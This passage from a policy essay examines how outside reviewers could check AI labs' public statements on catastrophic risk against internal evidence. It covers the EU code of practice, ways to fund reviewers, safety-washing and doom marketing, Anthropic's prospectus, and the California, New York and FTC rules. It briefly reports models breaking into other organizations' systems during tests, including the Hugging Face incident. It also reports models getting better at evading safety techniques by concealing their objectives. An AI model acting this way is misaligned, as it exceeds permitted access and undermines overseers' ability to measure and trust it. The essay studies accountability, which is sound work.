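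All these arrangements are voluntary. The European Union has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to test their most capable models and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the models, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

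A lab can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the lab cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a lab that offered unattractive terms could end up using it often.

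The code deals with access and competence better than with independence, because the lab itself finds and appoints the evaluator. The European AI Office receives a full report on each model, but the public may get only a summary. The evaluators test the model, so a favorable result would not show that the lab's press release, prospectus and safety framework agree with what its staff know. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

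### Evaluators inside the labs

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation to place evaluators inside the leading labs, alongside mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see far more than those who receive selected documents. They would hear about a failed test the day it happened and could question the person who ran it. They might also catch misleading statements made in an emergency, which a provider hired afterwards would be too late to stop. As a small precedent, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems.

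Evaluators may start to think like colleagues of the people they check. They eat lunch with the company's staff, pick up its assumptions and may hope to work there one day. Supervisors with permanent desks inside large banks face the same problem. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, as would the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people who move between labs and audit firms. Both remedies reduce expertise, because a new evaluator needs months to learn how a lab works.

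Amodei's plan also faces political opposition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Established labs could benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but the objection is weaker if the rules apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. It also gives little reason to oppose inspections of Amodei's own company.

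### Who should pay

#### The company

In most industries, companies pay for their own checks, including audits of their accounts and verification of forest carbon credits. This system is quick to set up, and the cost falls on the business that creates the risk. It can also grow with demand, which matters because reviewers would need several million dollars a year for each lab at the higher AI Assurance Levels.

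The Gujarat trial shows the main objection, and credit ratings provide another example. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The problem is worse with the labs because there are so few of them that an assurance provider might lose a quarter of its income if it lost one as a client.

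Brundage and colleagues would reduce these pressures by requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and by standardizing contracts so that labs cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the American body that oversees auditors of listed companies. They still call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

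#### A pooled fund

Labs could instead pay into a fund that hires the reviewers, so that no lab could withhold payment from a reviewer who upset it. A 1% levy on revenue would raise $5 million a year from a lab with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the stricter duties in California's SB 53. That would pay for several audits at the second AI Assurance Level.

The labs would be tempted, though, to fill the fund's board with friends. If contributions were voluntary, a dissatisfied lab could leave, and a fund with only a handful of contributors would then lose much of its income. The Gujarat trial doesn't show whether such a fund would last, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the plants did not have to contribute. A fund for AI would probably need a legal duty to pay and a board without lab employees. It should choose each lab's reviewers at random from those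 with the expertise to review that lab.

#### Government

A government can pay reviewers out of taxes and, unlike a charity or an accounting firm, can pass a law requiring a lab to open its files. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a public body, has recruited specialists to test advanced models, but it has relied on labs' cooperation for access.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. They buy AI for their armies, want their national companies to win and may prefer to keep an alarming result secret. Their budgets can disappear after an election, and public salaries make it hard to hire people whom labs would pay far more. Public inspections failed in Gujarat, which is why its High Court created the private audits. The regulator then gave most audit reports only a cursory look because it assumed they were wrong. Yet plants polluted less once auditors reported more honestly,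 probably because the same regulator could fine the plants or cut off their electricity.

#### Donors

Donors fund METR, so it doesn't rely on money from clients or the government. This arrangement is hard to expand because, as founder Beth Barnes has explained, METR must compete with the labs for people who understand the latest safety research. Donors may also have strong views about AI risk, and a lab that disliked a finding could blame the donors for it.

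None of these arrangements guarantees access. A lab could still turn away a reviewer who is well paid from a pooled fund. The most promising combination would be a compulsory fund that pays flat fees, an independent board that assigns the reviewers, and a law that lets them see the records and publish their conclusions without the lab's consent. The government would write the law and punish labs that broke it, but it would not assign the reviewers. For the measurable parts of a lab's claims, a second team should repeat a random share of the reviewers' work without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

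## Misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk

A reviewer with full access to a lab's records still has to decide whether the lab's public statements are misleading. A lab can mislead people about catastrophic risk by understating it, overstating it or leaving out contrary evidence. Suppose a lab's staff estimate a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe next year. The lab would understate its staff's estimate by calling the risk negligible, and overstate it by telling journalists that disaster is likely unless governments act. If it announced that outside experts spent 200 hours attacking the model but left out that they succeeded, it would mislead people without saying anything false, much as Keurig did about its recycling tests.

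An omission can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate a risk. For example, a lab that wants its model to seem powerful could publish one alarming test result and leave out nine that were not alarming.

Critics who think AI labs understate catastrophic risk accuse them of safety-washing, while those who think labs exaggerate it accuse them of "doom marketing". Anthropic has faced both accusations.

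### Safety-washing

A lab can safety-wash without saying anything false about a model, because the term also covers making a company seem more committed to safety than it is. For example, a lab could set up a safety team and feature it in publicity, but give it no authority over releases. It could work on whichever safety problem is most convenient. It could also use "safety" to mean that its chatbot is polite and unbiased, and let readers assume that it is also making progress on catastrophic risk. A lab has less reason to fund genuine safety work if customers and recruits cannot distinguish it from safety-washing.

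One objection is that nobody can identify fake safety without a standard for real safety. A critic of an oil company can compare its slogans with its carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for how safe an AI model is. A lab that puts most of its effort into blocking dangerous requests may sincerely think this matters most. A critic who prefers more research on misalignment may then accuse the lab of deception when they only disagree about priorities.

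This is a good objection to accusations that broad claims such as "our model is safe" are misleading. It is weaker when the claims are about a company's commitment, because many of those depend on ordinary facts. An outsider with access could find out how many people work on the safety team, how much computing power the team gets and whether it has ever delayed a release. Greenwashing is also less different than it looks, because courts had to decide what "clean energy" and "carbon neutrality" meant to readers, which they could not do by measuring emissions.

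Real accusations often combine claims an outsider could check with claims nobody could. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a post accusing Anthropic of opposing several kinds of AI regulation while maintaining a public image of supporting strong oversight. According to the post, the company also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy over time without openly acknowledging it, and its real mission is commercial and strategic. An outsider could check the first charge against lobbying records and the second by comparing versions of the policy with what the company announced, but the third is an opinion about the company's motives.

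The public evidence on these charges is mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and it publicly explained its February 2026 decision to drop the commitment to pause. That explanation doesn't show whether the company was equally open about earlier changes.

### Doom marketing

Doom marketing means exaggerating the dangers of a product to make it seem powerful. A customer who hears that a model can break into well-defended computers may conclude that it is also excellent at ordinary programming. The State of AI, an online publication, argued in September 2026 that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it helped the company stand out from competitors.

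A company can also lose business when its AI is considered dangerous. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Anthropic disputed the basis for the order, saying that the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards involved minor, previously known software flaws that other publicly available models could also identify.

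Anthropic stressed how dangerous its technology was in April, when it announced an earlier Mythos model, but played down a particular danger in June. Both statements may be right, since they were about different things. But an assurance provider should read such statements together, because a company's incentives can change within weeks.

Incentives cannot settle whether a warning is misleading. A warning can help sales and still be accurate, so the evidence has to decide.

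#### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case so far. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The company also launched Project Glasswing, a program costing more than $100 million in which those organizations used the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

Skeptics accused the company of exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. In June, the research organization Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked separately at finding flaws in software and at developing exploits, which are working methods of attacking those flaws.

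Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit development was real and large. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the number of publicly catalogued flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search. A team that normally finds 100 flaws for $1 million and then finds 500 for $5 million may simply have searched more.

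The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

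If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead is about 2.8 times as capable as expected (2^(7/4.7)). If it doubles every eight months, the model is about 1.8 times as capable. These figures are rough because Epoch AI and the institute used different measures, but they suggest that competitors would soon catch up.

Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploit development, so the accusation of doom marketing fails there. Whether the accusation holds for claims about finding flaws is unresolved. A lab that advertised how many flaws it had found without disclosing how much it had spent finding them could mislead people by omission, even if every flaw were real.

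GPT-5.5's equal benchmark ranking is weak evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger of its own model. If the two models are similarly dangerous and only Anthropic warned about it, Anthropic may have said too much or OpenAI may have said too little, and the benchmark cannot show which.

Some people who took the warning seriously have had doubts. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer on the model drew accusations of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). His argument that they had not began with the limits of the benchmarks critics cited.

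*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that the debate no longer mattered by late June because models that anyone can download were improving so quickly. This may be true for people defending computer networks, who must prepare for such attacks whichever company was right. But whether Anthropic's statements in April were misleading still depends on the evidence the company had at the time.

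### Anthropic's prospectus

The State of AI also pointed out that a share prospectus is a much more serious place to discuss extinction than a social media post, because the company's officers and directors sign it and large banks underwrite the sale. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's, and calls the warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history".

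The length of a risk disclosure alone is weak evidence of candor or hype. Companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before an initial public offering (IPO), as IPO expert Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The well-known phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" comes from a heavily qualified sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose such risks if people developed and operated them without appropriate safeguards. The company stated only that some people have these concerns, a claim that would be almost impossible to prove false. ABC News went further in its summary, writing that Anthropic says "its products" could pose an existential risk.

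Other passages are more definite and easier to check:

- **Weapons.** Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. A reviewer could compare this with the company's test results.
- **Safeguards.** It called its safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A reviewer could look for these failures in the incident records.
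- **Measurement.** The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", as Nolan reports. A reviewer could ask the researchers whether it already has.

Companies can get into legal trouble by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived part of a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Investors said that Alphabet had referred them to general warnings about privacy and security without disclosing a flaw it had already discovered.

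In its prospectus, Anthropic similarly warned that AI systems "could" take harmful actions without human intervention, although Claude models had already broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The company had disclosed those incidents before it published the prospectus, so investors could have known about them. When incidents are not public, only someone with access to the company's records can check whether a risk described as hypothetical has already occurred.

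Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long analyses of AI companies' documents, thought by contrast that the prospectus downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as a routine problem.

Mills and Mowshowitz could both be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a share offering but restrained compared with what some of the company's own people have said about extinction.

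### What executives and staff said

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, although he considers the risk from current models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

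These statements differ from each other, and from the company's documents, in what they cover:

| Source | Statement | Systems and period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Low risk of catastrophe from automated research, with less confidence than before | Particular models at the time |
| Coxon, September | The people building AI believe it "could kill us all" | AI in general, by the end of the decade |
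| Hubinger, September | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | AI in general, within the next decade |
| Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI in general, no period reported |
| Prospectus, October | Concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks" | Sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards, no probability |

A 10% risk over a decade is compatible with a low risk today only if most of the danger comes later. Spread evenly, it would be about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)), and few people would call a 1% annual chance of human extinction low. Hubinger's position is consistent because he expects the danger to come from much more capable systems that improve themselves. The practical problem is knowing when the risk is no longer low, and a lab that publishes a risk report every few months could be late in telling the public.

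Coxon also contradicted the theory of doom marketing. He wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their alarm. So far this is one former employee's account. To test it, an investigator would need to compare those statements with messages, meeting notes or interviews with the people he had in mind.

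Fear inside a lab does not prove danger either, and security specialists outside the labs have drawn calmer conclusions from the same incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits declined to predict the future, but told Scientific American that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He suggested that better security practices may be the more attainable place to start (Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

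Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents that autumn. In July it had described the first three as more operational failures than alignment failures, because test environments had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it gave more weight to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Hall took the change as a sign that the labs cannot decide how to address the problem. But a company should revise its explanation when it learns more, and the July explanation would have been misleading only if Anthropic already had good evidence against it.

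### Can one employee's estimate contradict a filing?

Hubinger's 10% estimate does not contradict the prospectus. The company gave investors no probability of extinction, and it acknowledged in its sentence about existential risk that people inside the organization are worried. Hubinger did not publish a method for his estimate, so it is an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, a company does not have to disclose every opinion that differs from its own.

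The answer could change if the company had told investors something more reassuring, such as "we consider the risk of human extinction from advanced AI to be remote". Concern from one engineer in another department would be weak evidence against that statement. The same concern from the head of the team that studies the problem would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the chief executive's estimate were similar, as it is at Anthropic, where Amodei's range starts at 10%.

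Another part of Hubinger's post was less widely quoted but is more useful to someone checking the company's claims. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on the way to having such a plan. Whether a company has a plan is close to a matter of fact, and an outsider could ask to see it.

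Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a company whose core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and which expects to lose to its rivals without it. If a lab sold shares on such a plan and implied that it knew how to keep the resulting systems under control, a senior researcher's statement that no such method existed would seriously contradict what investors were told about the business. They would have a much stronger complaint about that than about a disagreement over percentages.

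A lab could avoid awkward comparisons between its official statements and its employees' posts by telling staff to stop posting. Critics can find inconsistencies most easily at companies that let staff speak publicly, so a regulator that punished every inconsistency would reward companies that keep their staff quiet. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody of the coming prospectuses, touched on this difficulty in a risk factor about employees who are free to alarm the public on social media and might leave if the company stopped them.

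### What the law prohibits

Two US states have passed laws specifically against misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk. Federal law against deceptive practices is much older and broader.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal Trade Commission Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Ban on deceptive practices since 1938 |
| Covers | A developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, its management of that risk and its safety framework | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Deceptive practices in commerce generally |
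| Honest mistakes | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | The same | No general exemption |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Usually no fine for a first violation, but fines for breaking an order |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their own frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers, those above the law's revenue threshold, from misleading people about whether they follow their safety frameworks.

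The ban is broad in some ways. It can apply to an interview or a blog post, because the legislature did not limit it to formal reports or statements made to customers. It also covers more than reassuring statements, so a lab that knowingly exaggerated the danger of its model could break the law.

But the ban covers only risk from the developer's own frontier models. If a chief executive says that AI in general might destroy humanity, a court could well decide that the statement is about the future of a technology, not any model the company has built. Many of the most alarming and most reassuring statements are about AI in general.

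SB 53 also exempts any statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". This would not protect an executive who sincerely believed that a model was harmless if the company's own tests clearly showed otherwise, but it probably would protect one who relied on careful tests that later proved wrong. The exemption is close to the Australian test of reasonable grounds, but Australian law requires the company to produce evidence, while SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith.

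The penalties are small. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or $1 million about every eight minutes. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million and no good-faith exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the lower penalty and the added exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The law also bars developers below the revenue threshold from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

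The attorney general also needs to find out that a statement is misleading. The law protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report violations. The new protection covers only reports through these channels, so it would not by itself protect a researcher who posted the same concern on social media.

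A critic quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because a court might find their statements misleading. The exemption for reasonable statements reduces this danger, and the law requires large developers to publish risk summaries, so they cannot stay completely silent. The worry is more convincing for interviews and social media, where a cautious lawyer could tell executives to say nothing. The public would then lose their unguarded remarks, which are sometimes the most informative.

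#### New York

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same ban and the same exemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties, originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, to amounts closer to California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

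New York's act is stricter than California's in a few respects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that one has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. The developer's framework must also describe "in detail" how it handles the risks. But neither act requires an independent check of the company's statements. In 2026, Illinois's legislature passed a bill that would require independent audits of labs' safety practices, and Faegre Drinker reported in June that the governor planned to sign it.

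#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual advertising claims before making them, much as Australian courts do for predictions.

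The FTC's case under this power would be strongest where a claim about catastrophic risk is also a claim about how well a product's safeguards work. If a lab tells business customers that its coding agent cannot act outside a secure environment, the claim could easily affect what they buy. But the FTC might struggle to show that anyone chose a chatbot because of an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

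### Allegations and investigations

By autumn 2026, labs were facing several accusations and official inquiries related to these laws. None of those described here is a finding that a lab broke the law.

#### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking SB 53.

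The framework requires special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage, for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

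Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

That argument is persuasive as a matter of good practice, because a company that interprets its own rule after seeing its test results can choose a reading that it passes. An assurance provider would insist on settling the criteria first. Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to say, because a court would have to decide what the framework required and, if OpenAI misdescribed its compliance, whether it did so reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 also penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exemption would not excuse that failure, because it covers only misleading statements.

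Even on OpenAI's reading, someone would have to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A reviewer would want to know what result on the proxy tests would have counted as autonomy, and whether OpenAI had decided this beforehand.

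In February, California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

#### Florida's lawsuit

On June 1, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in state court under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state alleges that OpenAI used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to Faegre Drinker, the complaint links the chatbot to mass shootings, self-harm and addiction, especially among minors.

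These harms are terrible, but most of them are too small or too scattered to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. The case is still relevant because Florida's attorney general says that OpenAI ignored "internal and external safety warnings". If the case gets far enough, Florida could demand those internal warnings and compare them with what OpenAI told the public, without needing a law about AI.

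#### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states warned Altman in a letter that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. The letter was based on public reporting and did not begin a lawsuit.

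The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its internal reviews and public statements on the incident, and its records of earlier incidents and of any concerns people had raised about safeguards for testing. An investigator would need all of these to judge whether OpenAI had described its testing honestly. The attorneys general also asked the company to make sure nobody suffered for reporting problems.

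One of their requests could make future claims harder to check. After a test harmed another company, they understandably wanted OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it can run them safely. But a lab learns how dangerous a model is partly from such tests, so without them it would have weaker grounds for calling the risk low or high.

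#### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the potential risks their technology poses to consumers, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News). It had opened the investigation that summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

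An investigation does not mean that either company deceived anyone. It matters to outsiders mainly because the FTC, unlike METR, can obtain a company's documents without its permission, and can demand them before accusing it of anything. FTC staff could compare a lab's claims about its safeguards with its records. But such investigations are largely confidential. If the FTC closes this one without bringing a case, the public may never learn whether the companies' claims matched their records.

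## What verifying a lab's statements against its internal evidence would require

An investigator who obtains a lab's records still has to compare them with the lab's public statements. An assurance provider could make that comparison regularly and publish the result, without waiting for anyone to allege a violation. A favorable result would be verified consistency, meaning an independent conclusion that the lab's public risk statements fairly reflect its internal evidence at a stated date.

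Internal evidence is the information a lab holds about a risk, including test results, incident records, forecasts, decision papers and staff dissent. A statement fairly reflects this evidence if a competent reader who relied on the statement would not materially change their view of the risk after seeing all the evidence. A statement can fail this test by making the lab's staff seem much less worried than they are, or much more.

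The provider can apply this test without knowing the true risk. If a lab's forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the lab publishes "about 1 in 10,000", the statement fails whichever forecaster is right. Nobody has agreed criteria for calling a risk "very low", but the provider can do this test without them. It needs published criteria for the comparison, such as which results a lab must disclose and what range of probabilities each risk term covers.

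Those criteria should aim for what accountants call fair presentation. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISSA 5000, a company that reports under fair presentation criteria may have to disclose more than the reporting framework lists. Under compliance criteria, it only has to meet the listed requirements, so a lab could meet them all and still leave out the one test that contradicts the others.

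A lab could have verified consistency and still be wrong, dangerous or in breach of its own safety framework. It could also do well on those measures and still mislead the public about its evidence:

| Question | Yes, but the statements are not consistent with the evidence | No, but the statements are consistent with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | The lab calls a risk low although its tests suggest otherwise, and the tests turn out to be faulty | The lab accurately reports careful tests that missed a danger |
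| Is the model safe? | The lab exaggerates the hacking ability of a weak model | The lab admits that its model is dangerous and releases it |
| Did the lab follow its safety framework? | It runs every required test but publishes only the good results | It misses a deadline in the framework and discloses this |
| Did it use the same methods as last year? | It leaves out the same contrary test two years running | It changes a test for no good reason but reports the change and all the results |

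Accountants use the word "consistency" for the last question. In the IAASB guide to ISSA 5000, consistency is one of seven assertions that a provider may test. It means that the company applied the same criteria as in the previous period, or justified and disclosed any changes. Verified consistency, by contrast, means checking what a lab says in public against what it knows in private.

### The duty to read other information

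Assurance providers already have a duty close to checking a lab's statements against its internal evidence. Suppose a lab's annual report contains an assured section on its safety tests and a letter from the chief executive. The letter is "other information" because it appears in the same document as the assured section, but the provider was not hired to check it. ISSA 5000 requires the provider to read the letter before signing and consider whether it materially conflicts with the assured section or with anything the provider learned during its work.

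If the letter is materially wrong and neither the managers nor the board will correct it, the provider can withdraw or describe the error in its assurance report. The report must have a section on other information, where the provider describes any uncorrected error or states that it has nothing to report.

Financial auditors have had a similar duty for years. The IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015) gives an example of a misleading omission. If a company claims to present the performance indicators its managers use but leaves one out, the omission may mislead readers even though every published figure is right. A lab that publishes three of its four safety tests could mislead people in the same way.

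But the duty is too narrow for a lab's risk claims. ISA 720 covers only the annual report, as does the UK audit regulator's version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). The international standard expressly excludes prospectuses, so it would not cover Anthropic's. Under ISSA 5000, an interview or blog post is covered only if the company includes it in the document that contains the assured information.

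The duty also requires little of a financial auditor, who reads the other information but does not have to gather extra evidence about it and gives no conclusion on it. The auditor will notice a contradiction only if they happened to find the contrary fact during the ordinary audit. To verify consistency, a provider would have to cover statements wherever the lab made them, search for contrary evidence and sign a conclusion.

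### The procedure, applied to an invented lab

Suppose that on March 1 an invented lab, Alder, releases a model with this statement: "Our evaluations show that the model does not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons." Alder holds five relevant records:

| Record | Finding |
|---|---|
| Written exam on weapons biology | The model scored 41%, below Alder's threshold of 60% |
| Expert review of the model's instructions | Experts judged none of 40 sets of instructions usable |
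| Attack test on the released version | None of 300 attempts got past the safeguards |
| Laboratory trial with novices, using a version without refusal training | 12 of 30 people with the model completed a key step, compared with 5 of 30 without it |
| Memo from the biologist who ran the trial | The planned statement "is not supportable", and Alder should delay the release |

Alder hires an assurance provider, which works under ISAE 3000 but borrows procedures from ISSA 5000. Alder's managers sign a statement that its public claims fairly reflect its internal evidence, so that the provider has an assertion to check.

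The provider starts with Alder's own list of its public claims about catastrophic risk and adds to it by searching the company's website, filings, testimony, interviews and sales material. It then splits sentences that make more than one claim. In the March 1 sentence, Alder claims both that the model does not meaningfully help novices and that the company's evaluations show this. The second claim is much easier to check.

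The provider and Alder then fix a date, say March 31. The provider compares every statement still in circulation that day with the evidence Alder held that day and the evidence it held when it made the statement. The first comparison identifies claims that have gone out of date. The second stops Alder from using good results from late March to excuse a claim it had no basis for on March 1.

Next, they define which records count as evidence. These should include drafts, chat messages and recordings of meetings, because staff may raise doubts there before anyone writes a formal paper. The definition also needs a rule for documents that Alder's lawyers consider privileged, or managers could hide an awkward memo by copying in a lawyer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a lab refuses access without adequate justification.

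The provider must then test whether it has the results of every evaluation. Alder's folder contains only the first three tests, and nothing in it shows that a fourth is missing. The provider therefore looks for records that tests leave elsewhere, such as computing logs, laboratory bookings and payments. It finds that Alder paid 60 volunteers in January, asks what they did, and learns about the trial. Alder's managers must also state in writing that they have handed over all the relevant information. If they won't, ISSA 5000 requires the provider to decline to give a conclusion or to withdraw.

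Once it has the records, the provider compares each claim with the evidence for and against it. The managers rightly point out that the trial was small and used a version of the model without refusal training. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur in about 4% of such trials. The attack test suggests that the released version would have refused to help.

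The provider has to judge whether the omission is material, meaning whether the missing information would change what readers decide. It does not have to decide who is right about the danger. The omitted trial probably would change readers' decisions, because it was the only evaluation in which novices used the model in a laboratory, and its result was evidence against the lab's statement.

The provider also records the biologist's dissent, the evidence for it and the managers' answer. ISSA 5000 already requires a provider to document how it dealt with information that conflicts with its final conclusion on a significant matter. For verified consistency, the provider should record all serious dissent, including dissent it discounts.

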